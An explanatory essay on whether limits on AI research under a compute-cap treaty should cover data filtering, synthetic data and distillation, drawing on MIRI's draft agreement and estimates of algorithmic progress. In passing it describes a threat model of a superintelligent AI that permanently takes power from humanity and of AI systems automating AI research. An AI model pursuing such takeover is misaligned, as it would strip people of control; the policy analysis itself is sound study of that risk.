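# Data curation, synthetic data and distillation under limits on AI research

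## What a compute cap limits, and the data and distillation work it leaves open

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train a single AI model. People who want governments to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems have made such caps central to several draft treaties, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. But developers can also improve a model by choosing better text to train it on, having another model write training text for it, or training it to imitate a larger model. Some of the draft treaties therefore restrict research as well as compute, and people who agree about the cap can still disagree about whether the research restrictions should cover work on training data and imitation.

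### What the cap counts

To train a language model, developers run text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correct the numbers until the network predicts the text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

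A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. This estimate depends only on the number of parameters and tokens, not on what the text says or who wrote it. A page of spam, a page of a good textbook and a page written by another AI system all add the same amount to the count if they contain the same number of tokens.

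The usual measure of the value of better methods or data is the compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrated it with invented figures. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. An improvement with a multiplier of 2 halves these costs, so 40 per cent costs $5 million and 60 per cent costs $50 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds such improvements, many of them small (about 1.2), some around 2, and occasionally one around 10.

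Suppose a law limits every developer to $10 million. With the old methods, that gives a capability of 40 per cent. A multiplier of 10 gives the capped developer what used to cost $100 million, which is 60 per cent, so capability rises by half under the same cap. A multiplier of 2 gives roughly 46 per cent, if capability rises evenly with each tenfold increase in spending. Small gains can also compound to a large multiplier. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times each, if they work independently, multiply to a little more than 10.

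*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more exact definition. If a new training method A′ needs only compute C/f(C) to match the performance of an old method A with compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain, and the multiplier is the value of f at a chosen C. The gain is a function of C because some improvements are worth more at one scale than at another. A multiplier measured in a small experiment may therefore not hold in a run at the cap, which is a problem for any rule that sorts research by the size of its effect.

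*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the shift both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute. Catch-up progress is a fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress raises the highest capability any model has reached. Under a cap, the gain at fixed compute matters most, since developers will presumably train up to the limit and then look for ways to get more capability from that amount of compute. "Capability-advancing" has no agreed definition, but the broadest one, any work that lets a model do more with the same training compute, fits this case. If the cap is well below the compute used for the best existing models, much of the work that is capability-advancing in this sense will produce only catch-up progress for some time.

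Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explained why this works only for a time. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, such a model fits under the old cap, and eventually on clusters of chips too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the scale shrinks. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

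Barnett also classed continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which seems right, since nobody can withdraw a method once other people know it. Given estimates that the required compute falls threefold to sixtyfold each year, Barnett judged that a halt of more than a few months would likely need some restrictions on research. Scher (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, arguing that AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data, so controlling compute alone lets progress continue through the other two.

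### Filtering, mixtures, synthetic data and distillation

Data filtering means choosing which documents from a larger pool a model will train on. The pool is often a copy of much of the public web, where encyclopaedia articles and lecture notes are mixed with product listings, duplicate pages and gibberish. Developers remove some documents with simple rules, such as a minimum length. They remove others with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, and drop those with low scores.

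The data mixture is the share of training given to each source, such as web text, code or mathematics. Filtering determines which documents are included, and mixture design sets the shares. The share of mathematics, for example, can be increased at the expense of web text without changing the model or the total amount of training.

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. A developer might have a model turn an encyclopaedia article into questions and answers, or produce thousands of arithmetic problems with worked solutions. Models make mistakes, so developers often add a verifier, a check outside the generating model that accepts or rejects its output. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, and a test suite can do it for code.

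Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher answers many questions and the student trains on the answers. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can instead train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which hold more information than the single token the teacher produces. The student can learn in either way without seeing the data the teacher was trained on. It is usually smaller than the teacher, so it takes less compute to run.

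Data curation, synthetic data generation and distillation overlap. When a strong model writes text that a weaker model trains on, the text is synthetic data and the training is distillation. Filtering data can also involve distillation, since some developers have a large model grade a sample of documents and then train a quality classifier to reproduce the grades. A rule that banned one of these activities but permitted another would need a test for telling them apart.

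### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most developed proposal to combine a compute cap with limits on research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley where Barnett also works. MIRI believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with commentary, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement measures of eight proposals into 34 categories, and this draft has measures in 26 of them, more than any other proposal.

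No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in conference proceedings in July and still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

The draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand and wait for approval. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need no permission. Leading developers were already using more compute than the Strict Threshold allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly as a buffer against better algorithms.

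The Post-training Threshold, 10^23 FLOP, limits further training of a model after its first large run. Under the draft's definitions, any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues included this limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had publicly released the weights (the trained parameters). Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they can try to stop large modifications.

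Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s would stay outside the monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has. By MIRI's calculation, the cluster could reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in two years. Small experiments with data filters, data mixtures or student models would therefore remain physically possible without an inspector on site, even if the law forbade them.

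For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the controls would be much tighter. A Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, would keep an AI Technique Whitelist, and these runs could not use methods missing from it, however small their effect. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would check the code against the list, and training could not begin without written approval. Scher and colleagues would also treat the appearance of a novel method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. They left open whether the whitelist would list individual filters, mixtures or ways of generating synthetic data.

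Developers would have to disclose the code and all the training data for such a run. Staff of the technical body would examine the data under supervision, on site or through a secure system that logs their access, and could refuse the run if the developer did not give them enough access. According to the commentary, one purpose is to look for data that would train a model for dangerous tasks such as automating AI research. It is harder to say whether inspectors could also recognise a forbidden improvement in the data.

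The thresholds appear not to count the compute a teacher model uses to generate answers for distillation. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and a teacher's parameters do not change while it generates answers. Barnett describes a regime built on this draft in which people may keep using existing models. A model trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement could therefore generate the training data for a student that stays under the cap, unless the whitelist or the research rules prevented it.

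Those research rules are in Article VIII. A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort restricted research into two categories, controlled and banned. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to review by the division. Banned research must stop, and a state may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Someone who designs data filters could therefore continue under review if the division classed the work as controlled, but could not legally lecture on it if the division classed it as banned.

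### Two wordings of Article VIII

MIRI's governance team has published two versions of Article VIII, which differ a good deal in breadth. One is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt. The other is in the November 2025 report.

| | Version published with the book | November 2025 report |
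|---|---|---|
| Improvements covered | Any that raise model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use | Those that "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the compute needed for development |
| Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in the article | Permitted and encouraged if it does not advance general capabilities |
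| AI methods other than machine learning | All research restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Training methods for small or scattered hardware | Restricted, including methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricted if they enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities or serve to evade the thresholds |

Scher and colleagues narrowed the book's research ban but tightened its supervision of training. The book's version has no whitelist, and it lets a developer go ahead with a training run if the agency does not respond to the developer's report within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time.

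Neither version of Article VIII contains the words "data" or "distillation", but the book's version covers some data work through a definition. It places restrictions on improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models", which Article II of the same treaty defines to include "data curation, data generation". That covers filtering, mixture design and synthetic data. The November report keeps the definition almost word for word in its own Article II, but its Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which the report does not define. A lawyer could argue that this phrase covers data work because choosing the training data is part of the method, or that it doesn't because the drafters had a defined term that included data work and did not use it.

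The group's other writing suggests that they do have data in mind. The report attributes the rising capability of models at a given scale to improvements in "algorithms and data". Scher's later catalogue of ways to verify research restrictions includes reviewing training data for prohibited improvements, though it leaves aside which research to prohibit.

The definition doesn't mention distillation either, although the catch-all for "other training methods" could cover it. The choice of wording probably matters more here than it does for data, because distillation is largely a way to get a model that is more efficient to run. The book's version covers gains in the efficiency of deployment and use, so it would cover an improved way of distilling. The November wording concerns only the compute needed to develop a system, so it would seem not to cover a technique that only made an existing capability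 more efficient to run. It might cover a technique that produced a strong student for a small fraction of the usual training compute, and the clause on evading the thresholds could cover that technique as well.

The two adverbs in the November article have no numbers attached. On Amodei's scale, a multiplier of 10 is presumably dramatic and one of 1.2 presumably is not, yet thirteen multipliers of 1.2 can compound to more than 10 without any single paper crossing the line. In their notes on the article, the authors wrote that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train or more capable, which is close to the book's version and has no adverb. The article's text would leave most incremental work on filters and mixtures alone, while the notes point toward restricting it.

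An older draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), mentions data explicitly. It defines "algorithmic improvement" to include any advance in technique that reduces the computation, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, so a method that reached the same capability from half as much text would qualify. The treaty does not restrict such improvements. Instead, it provides for an annual review of the compute limit, which starts at 10^24 FLOP and would come down as methods improved. Barnett described the limits of this remedy.

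Under either of the MIRI versions, the Research Controls division would classify data work and distillation. The division interprets the categories and answers researchers' questions about what they cover. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the agency may change the boundary of restricted research immediately, and the change holds for thirty days before it needs approval from the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body.

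## The case for restricting anything that raises capability at fixed compute

The Research Controls division would need a principle for classifying data work. The simplest principle is also the broadest. It defines capability-advancing research as anything that gets more capability from the same training compute, whether it improves the model's architecture, the training algorithm or the training text. Scher, Barnett and their colleagues at MIRI come closest to holding this view. They argue mostly about algorithms, but their reasons also apply to data.

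### Three inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names the same three drivers of progress as Scher: compute, algorithms and data. It adds that the quality of data matters as well as the amount. A developer can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another.

Scher and colleagues argue that if only compute or only algorithms are limited, capabilities will improve through the other. They appear to count data as part of algorithms, since Article II lists data curation beside architectures and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). Barnett (2025) also counts data methods as algorithmic in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogues 36 innovations behind two openly released families of models. One of its six categories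 covers methods for processing and selecting data.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho defined software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. On a graph of capability against training compute, an improvement shifts the whole curve to the left. Ho's examples are rotary embeddings, a way of representing word order inside a model, and filtering training data. If each halves the compute needed, they shift the curve equally. A regulator worried about what the resulting model can do has no obvious reason to ban one and permit the other.

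### How quickly the thresholds erode

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement starts will then take

10^24 / g^n FLOP

after n years. The Monitored Threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is a hundredth of the Strict Threshold, so the requirement reaches it when g^n = 100, or n = log 100 / log g. With g = 3 this takes 4.2 years, and with g = 10 it takes two. After that, anyone could match the strongest model the agreement originally allowed without reporting the training run.

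Efficiency gains also raise what a developer can do at the cap. After n years, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what used to take 10^24 × g^n. If g is 3, it matches an old run of 10^26 FLOP after 4.2 years. The largest training runs had probably only just passed 10^26 FLOP when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. Within five years, a developer under an unchanged cap could therefore train a model comparable to the largest of that period.

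Monitoring gets harder too. Scher and colleagues point out that, to keep the same assurance, governments would have to shrink the largest unmonitored chip cluster by a factor of g every year. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in two and a half years if g = 3, and in a little over 14 months if g = 10. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

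Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, applied similar arithmetic to cheating on a pause. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) If the leading developer pauses, a rogue project has a tenth of its compute, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rogue project catches up in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about four and a half years.

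### How large is g?

MIRI's figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In simplified form:

L = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y0)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y0)))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y0 a reference year. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The exponential terms give each year the same effect as a larger model and more text. The compute needed for a given loss, estimated from these terms, halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

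Ho and colleagues could not tell whether later models needed less text because the text was better or because the algorithms used it better, so their estimate includes both effects. If the reason for restricting research is the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, exempting data work would let part of that fall continue, and the size of that part is disputed.

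Their study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. Ho, who included post-training, put the rate in 2026 at about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The table shows how long a requirement of 10^24 FLOP would take to fall to 10^22 under each estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor g (range) | Years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 4.7 (2.5 to 7.9) |
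| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 (2 to 50) | 2.6 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |

Other guesses are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's figure of about 4× a year. The high estimates, such as the 20× a year in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), cover only catch-up progress.

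None of these numbers is very reliable on its own. Ho found that the error bars across published estimates run from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval around the 2024 estimate to between 1.5 and 64. The statistical studies also tend to assume, falsely, that all developers have equally good software at any given time. One critic argued that correcting this could make the growth rate in Ho's later work as much as nine times slower. Still, a simple comparison supports a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculated a yearly factor of 2 to 5 from this comparison.

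A more serious problem is that the calculation holds g constant after governments cap compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect g to fall. It attributes 88 per cent of its extrapolated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the older LSTM architecture to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and amount of text. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. Since the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from scaling, and a cap would stop that part.

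Ho takes this seriously but notes that the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. Ho also suspects that improvements in data may depend less on scale. If so, a cap would slow other kinds of software progress more than data work, and data would account for a larger share of the remaining progress. That would make an exemption for data harder to defend on MIRI's terms. But it would also mean that g under a cap is lower than in the table, so the thresholds would last longer.

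### Sudden jumps

Scher and colleagues write that if the decline were steady, with g at exactly 3, governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. Inspectors would see the decline in the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could lower the thresholds in time. Scher and colleagues worry more about a single discovery that uses up several years of the margin at once.

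Their example is the transformer, the architecture Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. Ho and colleagues estimated that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a discovery of that size came on the first day of the agreement, a requirement of 10^24 FLOP would drop to 1.4 × 10^23. With g = 3 from then on, it would fall to the Monitored Threshold after 2.4 years instead of 4.2. If the factor were 45.7, it would take less than nine months.

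Scher and colleagues think that much better algorithms probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models do. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little compute that the thresholds would hardly matter. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says it might take one more breakthrough, or five, before AI systems are smart enough to build smarter ones.

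This part of the argument applies less well to data. The MIRI paper gives no example of a better filter or mixture that produced a jump like the transformer's. The closest case is distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for about 3 per cent of the training compute. But the teacher already had that performance, so the saving was catch-up progress. The case for restricting filters and mixtures rests mainly on the steady decline.

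### Why wait-and-see looks dangerous

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments should not let research continue and intervene only if the thresholds begin to fail. The paper lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. It rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, along with only four other developments: new paradigms, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, their release, and the release of AI models that can run autonomously. It rates successful tampering with chip monitoring as reversible and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse.

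Algorithmic progress also makes other failures worse. In Barnett's scheme, it can directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, and it increases the danger from training spread over many small clusters. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. If AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve much less.

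Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. The reasoning is that governments can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but they cannot make people forget a method. This applies to a recipe for filtering text as much as to a new optimizer. The argument is weaker as a reason to restrict every small improvement, because early restrictions also have downsides, some of them permanent.

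### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They present their claim as mainly descriptive, saying that preventing superintelligence requires stopping this research, whatever one thinks of research bans in general. A reader who doesn't share that aim, or who thinks the risk is small, has little reason to accept the ban.

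Many critics will object that an inclusive rule is too broad. Scher and colleagues hope their ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. They exempt work on specific applications, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. Both replies are weaker for data work. People who compile expert-written answers in medicine or law may see their work as a specific application, while a developer may see the same answers as general training data. The data industry is also large. Surge AI, one supplier of training data, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Ho. Enforcing an inclusive rule would probably mean supervising many people who do not think of themselves as AI researchers.

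The ban would also delay benefits, but Barnett thinks safer and less destabilising development is probably worth some loss of speed. People could still use existing models, which reduces the loss. Carlsmith offers a rough way to weigh the rest. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough, with the threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects a pause to meet that threshold for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes that the pause works perfectly and has no side effects.

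Among the side effects of restricting research, Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A government would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary" to be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden research, and this would be much scarier than the surveillance needed to control chips. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal authority and multilateral control. They can also argue that research limits prevent another kind of surveillance, since unchecked progress would lead inspectors to monitor people's home computers.

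Their comparison with the present course supports a halt, but it gives less support to the research clause, because the alternative to that clause is a halt that limits only compute. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could make a compute-only halt work for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, by tightening the limits as algorithms improve. Those would also be the most valuable years for safety research. MIRI's own Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) allow for something similar in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They write that under a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, restricting algorithmic research would help but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. That is hard to reconcile with a g of 3, at which existing chips would become 243 times as effective in five years, but it makes more sense if progress slows sharply once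 compute stops growing.

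## Restricting what raises the frontier versus restricting what spreads it

A government that finds the inclusive rule too broad could narrow it to fit the harm the research ban is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a model more capable than the best that exists, it could adopt a frontier rule, which counts research as capability-advancing only when it helps raise the highest capability reached. If the aim is to keep existing capabilities from reaching more people and smaller computers, it could adopt a diffusion rule, which counts research when it makes those capabilities cheaper or easier to obtain. Ordinary distillation produces a small model that is roughly as capable as its teacher, or somewhat less, so a frontier rule would exempt it, but it would be the central case under a diffusion rule.

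### The case for a frontier rule

A frontier rule is meant to prevent superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define in their draft agreement as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also list cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, but they think humanity would probably survive those. Humanity could not recover from a system that permanently took power away from people. Existing models can't do that, and giving more people access to them doesn't make them more capable.

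A frontier rule would also be easier to accept, because people could keep running current models and adapting them to smaller machines. Barnett notes that continued use in general makes a halt politically easier. For the many models whose weights are already public, a ban on distillation would come too late to achieve much.

Whether a frontier rule has to cover distillation depends on which models exist when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that just running the models then available did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but they warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, or if somebody could modify it to do so. If such a model were already in circulation, distilling it would let an automated AI researcher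 run on many more computers, so a frontier rule would have to cover distillation.

### The case for a diffusion rule

Some harms could occur without more capable models if more people had access to the capabilities that already exist. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how more efficient training spreads capabilities, though they do not propose a ban on research. If a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed training budget, then as training gets more efficient, the company reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by the firm and eventually the individual. If the capability is finding security holes in software, the company can use its head start to patch them before anyone else can exploit them. In biology a head start may not help, because even a very capable protein model may not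 find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

A compute cap could shorten the leading developers' head start, which is perhaps the best argument for a diffusion rule during a halt. In Pilz and colleagues' model, leaders stay ahead because each gain in efficiency helps them too, but smaller developers catch up where performance reaches a ceiling. A cap would have much the same effect if leaders could not train anything stronger while everyone else closed the gap. Leaders would still own more chips and could run more copies of their models for defence.

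Spread is also hard to undo. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. No state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

By this test, a frontier technique matters less if it helps only in the largest training runs, at a few monitored sites, because a small group can't use it. But this year's most capable model spreads in later years, so a rule that ignored the frontier would have more to contain each year. A rule that limited diffusion would also withhold benefits. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do, because their interests are wider.

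### How fast others catch up

Scher's December 2025 analysis *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* tried to measure how quickly the training compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. It distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is much harder to measure. Researchers can measure catch-up progress using release dates, test scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, they would need to know, for example, how good a model a developer could have built in 2012 with that year's methods and far more compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

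Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a strong model can generate training data for weaker ones, and because its existence shows competitors that the capability is achievable.

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, which gave the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that threshold.

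The compute needed for a fixed score fell 16-fold each year at the median threshold. Averaging the thresholds with weights Scher chose gave a 57-fold yearly fall, which Scher rounded to 60. At these rates, the compute needed halves every 2.9 months and every 2 months, respectively.

One threshold accounts for much of the difference. At 45 points, the fitted line fell about 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first with an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. Without that threshold, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25.

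As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it cost more to use because it generates long chains of reasoning before answering. Scher estimated that running the index's tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

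After weighing other studies, Scher personally estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Scher included distilled models, which the main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude because their teachers' compute is not counted. Scher called the exclusion unprincipled for a study of catch-up, since developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. That seems right if the concern is diffusion, but excluding distilled models makes more sense for estimating how far a capped developer could push past the best existing model.

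### Shah's objections and the forecast

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have compensated for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Catching up with an inefficient leading model is easy, so Shah wanted a separate figure for catching up with an efficient one. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim, but noted that removing so few data points had changed the average a good deal.

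Shah objected more strongly to the spread of the results. Estimates from single thresholds ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year depending on which models Scher included, and a method that sensitive is hard to trust. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but noted that even the lower results were mostly above the threefold rate Scher had previously believed.

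They also disagreed about reasoning models. Shah thought the analysis overstated catch-up because newer models are more likely to have trained towards the benchmarks, and because reasoning moves some of the cost from training to use. Scher regarded reasoning as a real improvement in method, like the transformer, and thought the cost of use would rarely stop an attacker. One study had found that a language model could produce a working software exploit for about $24. Shah answered that running costs do matter on tasks at the edge of what models can usefully do. This disagreement is important for a diffusion rule because a model that is cheap to train but expensive to run reaches fewer people than one would expect from its training compute.

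Their forecasts were close. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. They predicted the least compute any model would use to reach 65 by 29 September 2026.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 per cent interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |

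Shah expected the underlying catch-up in methods to be slower than 13-fold, because benchmark scores overstate how capable newer models are, but agreed that threefold was too low.

Whether Shah's forecast held is unknown. Its date has passed, apparently without anyone publishing a result, and the index has changed. According to Globaia, which charts AI progress on its website, version 5 re-scored only the newest models, making it useless for comparisons going back to 2023. A score of 65 on the new version may not be equivalent to the 65 that Shah and Scher had in mind. Settling the forecast would require running the old tests on the small models of 2026 and finding reliable figures for their training compute.

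### The falling price of a benchmark score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, provide newer evidence on the cost of using a capability. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full report is Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*.

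Prices fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If this pattern held during a halt, with no new capabilities coming out, prices would keep falling, but much more slowly than the headline rate.

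Other measures show a smaller fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Among open models, after adjusting for falling hardware prices, it attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for the quality of the models on sale roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

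The lowest price of reaching a fixed score is probably the most relevant of these measures for a diffusion rule, since it approximates what somebody with a small budget can get. But much of what Roodman and Bye priced is access to models that companies run on their own computers. As Pilz and colleagues note, these companies can refuse dangerous requests or close accounts, and they lose that control once they release the weights. A 13-fold fall in price therefore doesn't mean that capabilities spread beyond companies' control 13 times faster.

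### Four projects under both rules

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and stronger models from before the agreement are still in use. Four groups ask whether their projects are allowed. The first has a better filter for web text. The second is compiling mathematics problems with solutions that a proof checker has verified. The third wants to distil an open model into one small enough for a laptop. The fourth is working on a new distillation loss, the formula that guides a student model's training by measuring how far its outputs are from its teacher's.

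| Project | Frontier rule | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Better web filter | Restricted if small gains count towards an eventual stronger model | Restricted, since existing capabilities become cheaper to train |
| Verified mathematics dataset | Restricted if it can teach a model more than existing models can do | Restricted if published, otherwise a low priority |
| Small model distilled from an open one | Exempt | Restricted |
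| New distillation loss | Exempt unless it helps students to pass their teachers | Restricted, more urgently than any single student |

Regulators would treat the filter much the same under either rule, but for different reasons. A regulator trying to limit the frontier would worry about how strong a model the filter might eventually help someone build, while one trying to limit diffusion would worry about how weak a computer someone could now use to train a model with an existing capability.

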